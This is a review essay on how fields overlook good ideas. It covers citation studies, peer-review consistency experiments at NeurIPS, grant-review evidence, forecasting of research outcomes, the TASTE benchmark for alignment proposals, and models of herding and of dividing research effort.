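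The stars do not seem to have blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three were journal editors. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. In line with this, the increase was about 18% where the star's research funding was above the median and 1% where it was below. The increase also seemed smaller in subfields where people mostly worked with one another, though that difference could be due to chance.

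This is the best evidence that a field can miss valuable work because of who leads it, but it is easy to overinterpret. The newcomers drew on more recent research and mostly did not build on the star's work, yet they rarely overturned what the subfield believed. The comparison also does not show what they would have done elsewhere, so the gain to science as a whole may be smaller than the gain to the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently. They also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept a true revolution. Machine learning after 2012 seems to fit those earlier findings, since the field turned to neural networks within a few years and the change did not depend on its leaders dying.

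### Large fields and fixed canons

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that fields neglect more new ideas as they grow, even though more people can try more things. They argue that reviewers who face too many papers judge new work by its relation to famous work, and that new ideas that arrive all at once compete for the same readers. They tested this on 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, of which artificial intelligence was among the ten largest.

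| Papers published in the field that year | Year-to-year correlation in the ranking of the 50 most cited papers | Share of new papers that are "disruptive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 10,000 | – | 27% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking never changed. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

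A large field's size may not be what keeps its canon stable. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that a young field may explore until it finds a fruitful approach, and then grow because of it. The stable canon would then be a result of success. They found that size had an effect beyond that of time, but could not rule out other causes. A field can also progress rapidly while its list of top papers stays fixed. The most cited paper in molecular biology has been the same since 1982, though few would deny that the field has advanced.

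Their most useful finding for machine learning is that papers in large fields rarely become famous gradually. According to their estimates for papers published in 1980, a successful paper in a field with 1,000 papers a year typically took nine years to reach the most cited 0.1%. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, it got there in less than one year or not at all. AlexNet rose suddenly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that mainstream researchers, who had thought deep networks impractical and theoretically inelegant, largely did not anticipate the shift that followed. A neglected idea in a crowded field may need a striking public result, because it is unlikely to win readers one at a time.

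### Is AI research narrowing?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed AI papers posted online as preprints. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each group. They concluded that topic diversity had stagnated in recent years, even as AI research boomed. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones, concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and were more influential.

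A measure of a field's diversity can fall even when no topic loses papers. One such measure is the chance that two randomly chosen papers are about different topics. If a field has 100 papers on each of three topics, the chance is about 67%. If one topic then grows to 800 papers and the others stay the same, it falls to 34%. Similarly, *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 the use of deep learning had grown faster than scientific output as a whole, while the use of two older statistical methods, linear and logistic regression, had stagnated or fallen behind. That is a large shift in attention, but some of it was surely deserved.

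The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson argued in 2024 that benchmarks had helped turn AI into a "monoculture". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their case. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other approaches faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame tests that reward accuracy above everything else, because developers can reliably make a deep network more accurate by making it larger. If researchers can publish in top venues only by beating the record, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Position* (2026) adds that these records are fragile, since the winner often depends on which test researchers use.

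But benchmarks also helped deep learning overcome stigma. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a lot of stigma and says it took striking results on a test everyone understood to start changing minds. He thinks acceptance might have taken many more years without such tests. Freiesleben and Zezulka likewise credit DARPA's shared tests with helping machine learning displace symbolic AI. Both sides may be right. A benchmark gives outsiders a fair chance only if their idea improves the score, and the benefits of much alignment work lie elsewhere.

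AI may also be narrowing other sciences. Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics scientists collectively studied shrank by nearly 5%. The tools may not be the whole cause, because people who adopt AI may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and AI best suits topics with plenty of data. But Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, found in simulations that AI can narrow research when it gives everyone the same advice.

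None of these measures can show that deep learning is a fashion, because that would require knowing how much attention it deserved.

### Ideas that leave no trace

Ke and colleagues began with 35.2 million papers but analysed only the 22.4 million that someone had cited at least once. The other 12.8 million, more than a third, could not count as sleeping beauties. Many were too recent to have been cited, and many probably deserved no readers, but we can't tell from the data whether some contained excellent ideas that nobody noticed. The data also leave out papers that reviewers rejected, such as the kind Bengio's students feared to write, and projects that researchers abandoned before writing anything.

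The same problem affects attempts to learn what good ideas look like. Yun, Kim and Jeong (2015), in *Anatomy of Scientific Evolution*, traced scientific terms through digitised English texts from 1800 to 2008. In their model, ideas that spread slowly but eventually became common tended to be stronger than ideas that became common quickly. This comparison leaves out ideas that never became common, and an unpopular idea that is spreading slowly today may turn out to be one of them.

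Because historians mostly study neglected ideas that later succeeded, they can estimate how often a supposed sign of quality appears among good neglected ideas, but hardly anyone has recorded how often it appears among bad ones.

### A base-rate calculation

Klinger and colleagues quote a 2017 interview in which the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum said he was inspired by backpropagation's late success. He hoped his own work might also succeed eventually, though it "might take another couple decades". Whether such a hope is reasonable depends on how often neglected ideas later succeed.

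Suppose that 20 of 1,000 neglected ideas are good, and that some sign appears in 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The sign would appear in 16 good ideas and 196 bad ones, 212 in all. Choosing among those 212 would raise the chance of picking a good idea from 2% to about 7.5%, but more than nine in ten of those ideas would still be bad.

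If each trial costs the same and always recognises a good idea, someone who tries all 212 pays for 212 trials and gets 16 successes. The trials pay only if a success is worth more than 212 ÷ 16, or about 13 times, the cost of a trial. Without the sign, it would have to be worth more than 50 times the cost. The answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Good ideas per 1,000 | Good ideas flagged | Bad ideas flagged | Share of flagged ideas that are good | Value of a success needed, in trial costs |
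|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 199 | 2% | 51 |
| 20 | 16 | 196 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% | 3.3 |

When good ideas are rare, ruling out bad ideas helps much more than catching every good one. If 20 of every 1,000 ideas are good, and a sign flags 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, about 7.5% of the flagged ideas will be good. Flagging all the good ideas would raise that share only to 9.3%. Flagging only 5% of the bad ideas, while still catching 80% of the good ones, would raise it to about 25%. If the sign were equally common among good and bad ideas, the share would be 2%, the same as picking at random.

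Trials can also miss good ideas. Someone who tested neural networks on a few thousand images in 2000 would have been disappointed. If trials detect only half of the good ideas, perhaps because the rest depend on something not yet available, a success must be worth more than about 26 times the cost of a trial to justify running trials.

Even a 13-to-1 threshold may be easy to meet when a trial takes a month and a success could change the field, but it is much harder to meet when a trial takes a whole career. Even with a sign this good, a researcher who has time for only five trials has about a 68% chance of finding nothing, while a funder who can pay for all 212 can count on some successes.

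## Experiments on how well experts judge research

Experts can help find good ideas among the neglected ones only if they can recognise good work before anyone knows how it will turn out. Researchers have tested this in conference reviewing, grant review and prediction contests. Experts can often spot weak work, but they disagree a great deal about which of the better work is best.

### Two committees, the same papers

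NeurIPS is one of the leading machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two independent committees review them. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that completed the process:

| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
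|---|---|---|
| **Committee 2 accepted** | 22 | 22 |
| **Committee 2 rejected** | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5%. Each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted, so a second round of reviewing would have changed about half of the conference programme. Because the sample was small, the true share that would have changed could be from 38% to 62%.

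*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment at NeurIPS 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% expected by chance. As in the first experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The 23.0% figure treats 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the figure would be 26.6%. Either way, reviewing had not become clearly better or worse. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulated pairs of committees using reviews from ICLR, another large conference, and found about the same disagreement as at NeurIPS 2021.

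Many of these disagreements were close calls. Disagreement in 2021 falls to 16% if we count as agreement the cases where a committee had marked its decision as one that could go the other way. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One chose 29 of the papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. This suggests that a panel of experts may not be able to pick out the few exceptional ideas among many.

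Careless reviewing cannot be the whole explanation, because in a survey at the 2021 conference, people who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which paper was better. Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score is personal. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, the shared part had a variance of 1.28 and the personal part 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

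### Scores and later citations

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

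The near-zero correlation makes reviewers look worse than they probably were. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) suggests that the cause is restricted range, meaning that the accepted papers all had high scores, which varied too little to predict much. If scores and log citations follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.30 across all submissions, and the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter, the correlation would be about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed correlation of 0.05 is still lower than 0.15, but not by much given its standard error of 0.05.

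Reviewers also said whether a paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. Among accepted papers, citations had a correlation of 0.16 with the impact rating and 0.25 with confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and papers easier to cite. If so, a reviewer's confidence may reflect how well the paper explains its idea.

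### Grant reviewers, novelty and expertise

Grant reviewers judge plans, so their task is closer to choosing a research agenda than that of conference reviewers, who judge finished work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The experiment randomly assigned each of 142 recruited researchers about 15 of 150 short proposals, for 2,130 evaluations in total. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

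Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a 10-point scale. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the lower scores cannot be explained by better proposals going to more distant evaluators. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more faults. If the closest experts alone had ranked the 150 proposals, the average proposal would have moved by more than 30 places. So it may be unfair to compare one research agenda's score from its own specialists with another's score from outsiders.

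The most novel proposals also got lower scores, by a similar amount, although at low levels of novelty a little more helped. This evidence is weaker because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues did not observe how good the proposals were, and they could not rule out that highly novel ones are worse on average. As the citation data showed, highly novel papers are more likely both to become big hits and to attract hardly any readers. A funder who wants dependable results could therefore reasonably give highly novel proposals lower scores, while one looking for breakthroughs should be slower to do so. Adding more reviewers would not help if they are all biased in the same direction.

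The strongest evidence for grant reviewers' judgement comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores consistently led to more publications and citations. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's earlier record. So reviewers knew something about the proposals that they could not have learned from that record alone.

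In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) objected that Li and Agha had included many grants with scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles. If you pick one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the more cited grant has the better score only about 54% of the time. The score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

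These findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' own data, grants that scored ten percentiles better had about 96 more citations on average, a large difference given that half of the grants had fewer than 128 in total. A funder choosing by score might not gain that much, because the NIH sometimes cut the budgets of grants with poorer scores, and newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. But citations vary so widely between grants that scores are almost useless for predicting how any one grant will do. Scores can therefore help a funder with thousands of grants, but they are of little use to a researcher choosing a single project. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers only identify the top fifth of applications, and that a lottery or the funder's priorities decide among them.

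### Guessing which idea will work

Citations are a poor measure of whether an idea works. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used questions with clearer answers in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, removed the results, and asked which method did better on more benchmarks.

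Twenty-five specialists in language processing judged 45 such pairs, with five specialists for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. They spent about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, no better than chance. Counting only the most accurate specialist in each topic, chosen after the answers were in, raised accuracy only to 60%. Many specialists wrongly favoured the more mathematically complex method.

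Wen and colleagues' AI system did better than the specialists, judging 29 of the 45 pairs correctly (64.4%). The system was a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it could read related papers published before the results came out. With so few test pairs, the specialists' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the system's from 50% to 77%, so this test does not settle which is more accurate. But the system also scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, up from about 52% before training. Whether a method will win is therefore partly predictable, and past results contain useful lessons that the specialists either had not learned or could not apply in nine minutes.

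This experiment also shows that agreement can be misleading. On average, each specialist agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues note is about the same as for conference reviewers. But the majority includes the specialist's own vote, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 68.75% of the time. The specialists agreed only slightly more often than that, and were no more accurate than coin tosses.

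Predicting which method will win is a narrower skill than research taste. Both methods in a pair aim at the same goal, and somebody had already thought them worth testing and publishing. The specialists did not have to judge whether the goal mattered or whether a failed method would work ten years later. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the task to 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. This provides more data, but results on a leaderboard usually come from different papers, which may have used different experimental settings. Wen and colleagues avoided such comparisons for that reason.

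### Ideas before and after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well opinions of a proposal survive the actual research. In an earlier study, experts had scored research ideas from people and from an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of the ideas, 19 by people and 24 by the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and wrote short papers. They could adjust details, such as which dataset to use, but not the central method. A panel of 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores out of 10 were:

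| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work, the AI ideas scored significantly higher on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance. Scores clearly fell more for the AI ideas. The scores before and after were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to end up slightly less exciting than the other AI ideas.

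The comments suggest that this happened because reviewers of the ideas often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, and that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing. Some of the AI model's ideas had also been attractive because they included studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with cheaper automatic tests. The researchers made this change to six ideas, but leaving those ideas out did not change the result.

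The ideas were all new ways of prompting language models, which people could test in three months, so we can learn little from the experiment about ideas that need large datasets or years of work. The second set of scores was still opinion, though better informed. Even so, an appealing proposal seems to be weak evidence of a good project, especially when its writer is good at making proposals appealing.

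### The TASTE benchmark

The most direct test of judgement in alignment is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues built to measure whether AI models can judge safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They began with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, which supports four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have inspired these proposals, and the researchers kept 45 questions, including some of their own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and automatic filters reduced them to three per question, leaving 135 proposals of roughly 200 to 250 words each.

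One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this improved quality but made the proposals somewhat less novel. As a result, TASTE probably contains few ideas that differ much from what established safety researchers already propose, so it is a weak test of whether experts can recognise neglected ideas.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated the proposals for each question, and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher could revise their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared a researcher's preferences with those of the two "held-out" researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. For proposals on the same question,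 the rates were:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance would give 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Only strongly confident judgements improved, and these made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Averaging the earlier scores of confident researchers with their partners' gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something beyond a second opinion.

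The researchers had about six minutes to rate each proposal alone and four minutes to discuss it. A commenter on the forum post by Baig and colleagues doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. An AI model's classification of 129 disagreements partly supports this doubt. The model attributed 17% mainly to misreading, 6% to confusing text and 9% to not knowing about earlier work, all of which more time might fix. More time would not necessarily resolve the 23% it attributed to different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% it attributed to different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility matter.

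To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that the same researcher had rated at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Most pairs combined proposals written for different questions, and often no held-out researcher had rated both. When none had, Baig and colleagues drew a held-out score for each proposal separately and compared the two.

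This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. On the 92 pairs that remained, held-out researchers agreed with the answers 77% of the time. Agreement would have been between 70% and 82% if the surplus pairs had been removed at random, and it falls to 70% without the four most frequent proposals. In their summary, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had rated in full. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so someone could do fairly well on TASTE by learning that person's preferences.

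The best of the 19 AI models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and the worst scored 41%. If all 19 had guessed independently, there would have been a roughly even chance of at least one reaching 60%. Two other results are better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it scored 69% on pairs from different questions when it could see the questions. It scored only 31% on pairs from the same question, where the models tended to reward whichever proposal answered the question more closely, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by an average of 17 points, but this comparison used only 18 pairs.

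In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran an informal test by entering two proposals in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program without telling the judges that an AI model had written them. Nobody noticed, and the proposals came 37th and last out of 74.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

TASTE measures agreement because there are no known right answers. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, and even if somebody had, the results might not have shown which ones would make advanced AI safer. So the 77% match rate for held-out researchers measures how well they predict a colleague's opinion.

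How often two judges agree limits how accurate they can be on average. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better. When the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right, and when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they agree 53% of the time, their average accuracy is therefore at most 53% plus half of the other 47%, or 76.5%, and at least half of that 47%, or 23.5%. If they agree 77% of the time, it can be anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%, because they could be right together or wrong together more often.

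If judges made their mistakes independently, we could estimate their accuracy from how often they agree. Two judges who are each right with probability p would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement would mean that each was right 80% of the time. (They could also each be wrong 80% of the time, but that is hard to believe of independent experts.) But alignment researchers are unlikely to make independent mistakes, because they read the same papers and learn from the same mentors. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten judges through one fellowship programme and one research centre, so their agreement may be another case of eigen-evaluation.

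Filtering can raise agreement for good or bad reasons. It removes close calls, where small errors decide the preference, and some judgements by people who misread the text. But it can also select the pairs where judges share a prejudice. Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs, only one of the two proposals uses a fashionable method, and judges always prefer it. On the other 60 pairs, they choose at random. Two judges will agree on about 70 pairs. If they feel confident only about the 40, filtering for confidence raises agreement to 100%. But if the fashionable method is as likely to succeed as its rivals, the judges are right about half the time before and after filtering.

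TASTE contains no evidence that this happened, and discussion that corrects misreadings should improve accuracy as well as agreement. But the 77% figure after filtering applies only to pairs that at least one researcher found easy. Someone choosing between serious alignment agendas will more often face a pair that the filters would have removed.

Cortes and Lawrence similarly point out that two conference committees would agree perfectly but choose badly if both accepted papers according to how many references they contained. Cortes and Lawrence add that it may be better for reviewers' mistakes to vary, because then no one type of paper will lose every time. A researcher with an unpopular idea has better prospects with ten funders who disagree with each other than with ten who share the same wrong opinion.

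### What a test of long-run accuracy would need

A better test would record experts' judgements of many alignment proposals, carry out the proposals, and check years later which had helped. The experiments so far suggest several requirements for such a test.

To learn how often experts reject good ideas, someone would have to carry out proposals that the experts disliked. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain why funded grants alone cannot validate reviewers' scores. First, most funded grants have good scores, and the few with poor scores are not typical of poorly scored applications. Second, funders ask applicants to fix the problems that reviewers found, so the funded project differs somewhat from the one the reviewers judged. A lottery among all plausible proposals would solve the first problem, and New Zealand's Health Research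 Council already uses one for some of its grants.

The outcome also cannot be the same community's opinion. *TastyBench* measures taste by how quickly papers gather citations, but describes this measure as probably flawed. For some alignment work, a better measure would be whether a method still works on models built after the experts judged it, or whether it finds faults that another team deliberately hid in a model. Neither test would work for conceptual research or show whether a method will control far more capable systems.

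The test would need about 200 pairs, or 400 separate projects, to reliably distinguish a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. If each project took 103 hours, as in Si and colleagues' experiment, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to complete them all. If each took two people four months, as in the Fellows Program, the total would be about 270 person-years. AI agents could reduce the work needed for many of the experiments. But if only 2% of the ideas are good, 400 projects would include only about eight good ones, so the test would better measure whether experts can rank ordinary work than whether they can recognise a rare success.

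Finally, someone would have to check the results more than once, because a panel that favoured symbolic AI over neural networks in 1965 would have looked right in 1975 but badly wrong in 2015.

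## Mathematical models of herding and of dividing research effort

Experts who are poor judges on their own might still do well as a group if each contributed some evidence and their mistakes cancelled out. Economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to show that this can fail when sensible people copy one another until nobody uses their own evidence. They have also modelled how many researchers should work on each approach to a problem, and whether ambition or grant committees would produce that division. These results depend on the models' assumptions, so we need to check whether those assumptions hold in alignment.

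### Information cascades

Bikhchandani and colleagues built the best-known model of herding. In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint about which it is. They can see what earlier people chose, but not the hints behind those choices. Suppose every hint has a 70% chance of being right:

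1. The first person follows their own hint.
2. The second person can work out the first one's hint from the choice. If the two hints agree, the second person makes the same choice. If they conflict, they cancel out, and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two people both adopted, the third should think there is a 75% chance that the option is good. A contrary hint lowers this only to 57%, so the third person adopts whatever their own hint.
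4. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third person's choice. They are in the same position as the third person was, and so is everyone after them.

Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two people make different choices, those choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh.

Suppose the option is good. The chance that the first two people both adopt it is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½), or 59.5%. The chance that they both reject it is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½), or 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases, the process restarts with the same odds. So about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong option (19.5 ÷ (59.5 + 19.5)). However large the group, it is right about 75% of the time, barely better than one person's 70%. If 21 people voted according to their own hints, the majority would be right 97% of the time.

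People in this model follow one another without being foolish or wanting to conform. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows this has good reason to doubt the paper, but if the second referee was following the first, the two rejections are little more evidence against it than one.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on little evidence. When hints are 70% reliable, one public result that is 65% reliable is enough to make the next person use their own hint again, even if thousands of people have joined the cascade. More public results also make people more likely to end up in a correct cascade. With hints that are 75% reliable, the chance that the thousandth person is in a correct cascade is 81% with no public results, 86% with one on average, and 98% with ten.

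Early choosers have a large influence. If the first person's hint is 71% reliable and everyone else's is 70%, the second person should copy the first, and so should everyone else. If the first person's hint is slightly less reliable than the others', the second person uses their own hint, and later people choose better. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest it may be best for the least expert people to choose first, but they doubt this would happen on its own. A research group could arrange it by asking junior members for their opinions before the director speaks.

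The model fits a newcomer to alignment who chooses an agenda mainly by noticing where respected people work. It fits less well when researchers publish their reasons, because others can then see the hints as well as the choices. The basic model also lets people only adopt or reject. If they can choose how much to invest, others can infer their confidence from the amounts, and the herds in the basic model disappear. Chari and Kehoe (2002) reply in *On the Robustness of Herds* that herding survives if people can also choose when to act.

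A cascade is hard to identify from its outcome. Researchers moved to neural networks quickly after AlexNet, as people do when a cascade breaks. But AlexNet's large margin of victory would also have persuaded people who had been weighing all the evidence.

### Reputational herding

People may also copy others to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers may imitate other managers and ignore their own information. This is bad for society but can be rational for a manager who worries about how employers will judge them.

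Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that managers don't know which kind they are. An able manager's evidence is right 90% of the time and any other manager's 50%, so managers' evidence is right 70% of the time on average. Employers raise their estimate of the chance that a manager is able from 50% to 64% if the manager's choice proves right, and lower it to 17% if the choice proves wrong.

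Now suppose a project has a 55% chance of success, a first manager backs it, and a second manager has evidence against it. The two managers' evidence cancels out, so the chance is still 55%. If employers assume that managers follow their own evidence, the second manager can expect the employers' estimate to be about 43% after backing the project and 38% after opposing it. So the second manager backs it. Once employers understand this, they learn nothing from the second manager's choice.

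This can lose the firm money. If success brings in $1 million and failure costs $1.5 million, backing the project loses $125,000 on average. The manager backs it anyway, because employers judge managers by whether they were right and ignore how much was at stake. For the same reason, a researcher judged by success rate may avoid a project with a 10% chance of success, even if success would be worth a hundred times the cost.

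Scharfstein and Stein thought herding of this kind required able managers to make similar mistakes. Two able managers would then tend to agree, so disagreement would suggest that at least one was not able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this assumption is unnecessary. The original result depended on a special case in which managers could learn nothing about their own ability from their evidence. Outside that case, managers herd even when their mistakes are independent, as in the example above. But Ottaviani and Sørensen also found cases in which a manager who cares about reputation reveals evidence that a profit-seeker would have ignored.

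Two of the model's assumptions fit alignment badly. The first is that managers care only about their reputations, which is surely too cynical a view of people who chose a field because they were worried about AI. The second is that everyone soon learns who was right. In alignment this may take many years, and colleagues may judge a researcher by whether respected people agree with them. Researchers would then have an even stronger reason to copy, because a dissenter could not count on results to prove them right. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

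### How many researchers should work on each approach

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) considered the opposite problem, in which people all make the same choice because they follow the evidence. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* describes chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. Each has a better chance with X-ray images than by building models and guessing, so they all use X-rays, and "they are still working on the problem." Kitcher distinguishes believing in an approach from pursuing it. A chemist who thinks X-rays are the better method may still do more good by building models, because enough colleagues are already using X-rays.

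Suppose there are ten researchers and two methods. If n researchers work on method A, it succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). The first researcher gives it a 30% chance, the second adds 15 points, the third adds 7.5, and the total never reaches 60%. Method B works the same way but has a limit of 20%, so if n researchers work on it, it succeeds with probability 0.2 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ). If the methods succeed independently with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

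| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds | Expected credit for each person on A | Expected credit for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 63.9% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 65.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 7 | 3 | 66.6% | 8.5% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 4 | 66.7% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 5 | 66.2% | 11.6% | 3.9% |

Even though everyone agrees that A is three times as promising, the best split is six and four, because the last few people on A would add almost nothing.

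Kitcher then asked what would happen if the researchers were "ruthless egoists" who only wanted a prize. If a method succeeds, each person who worked on it has an equal chance of getting the prize, so their expected credit is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people working on it. When all ten are on A, the first person to leave raises their expected credit from 6.0% to 10.0%. The second raises theirs from 6.7% to 7.5%. A third would lower theirs from 7.5% to 5.8%, so the group stops with eight people on A and two on the other method. Its chance of success is then 65.8%, less than one percentage point below the best possible.

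Selfish researchers divide their effort less well when B is a long shot. If B's limit were below about 12%, the first person to move from A to B would lose expected credit, so nobody would move. Yet the group would benefit from having one person on B even if its limit were only 0.3%. Researchers can also neglect B by mistake. If everyone thinks B's limit is 10% when it is really 20%, nobody tries B, so nobody discovers the error.

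Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass. Suppose that A's limit is 60% and B's is 30%, and that each method needs four people to reach its limit. Under Kitcher's proposed curve, one person working alone on B would have only a 4.7% chance of success, so nobody would leave A, where each person can expect 6%. Two people who moved together would give B a 15% chance, or 7.5% each. Kitcher concluded that a field can benefit from powerful laboratory directors who take their whole group with them when they change direction. A funder could have the same effect by supporting several people at once.

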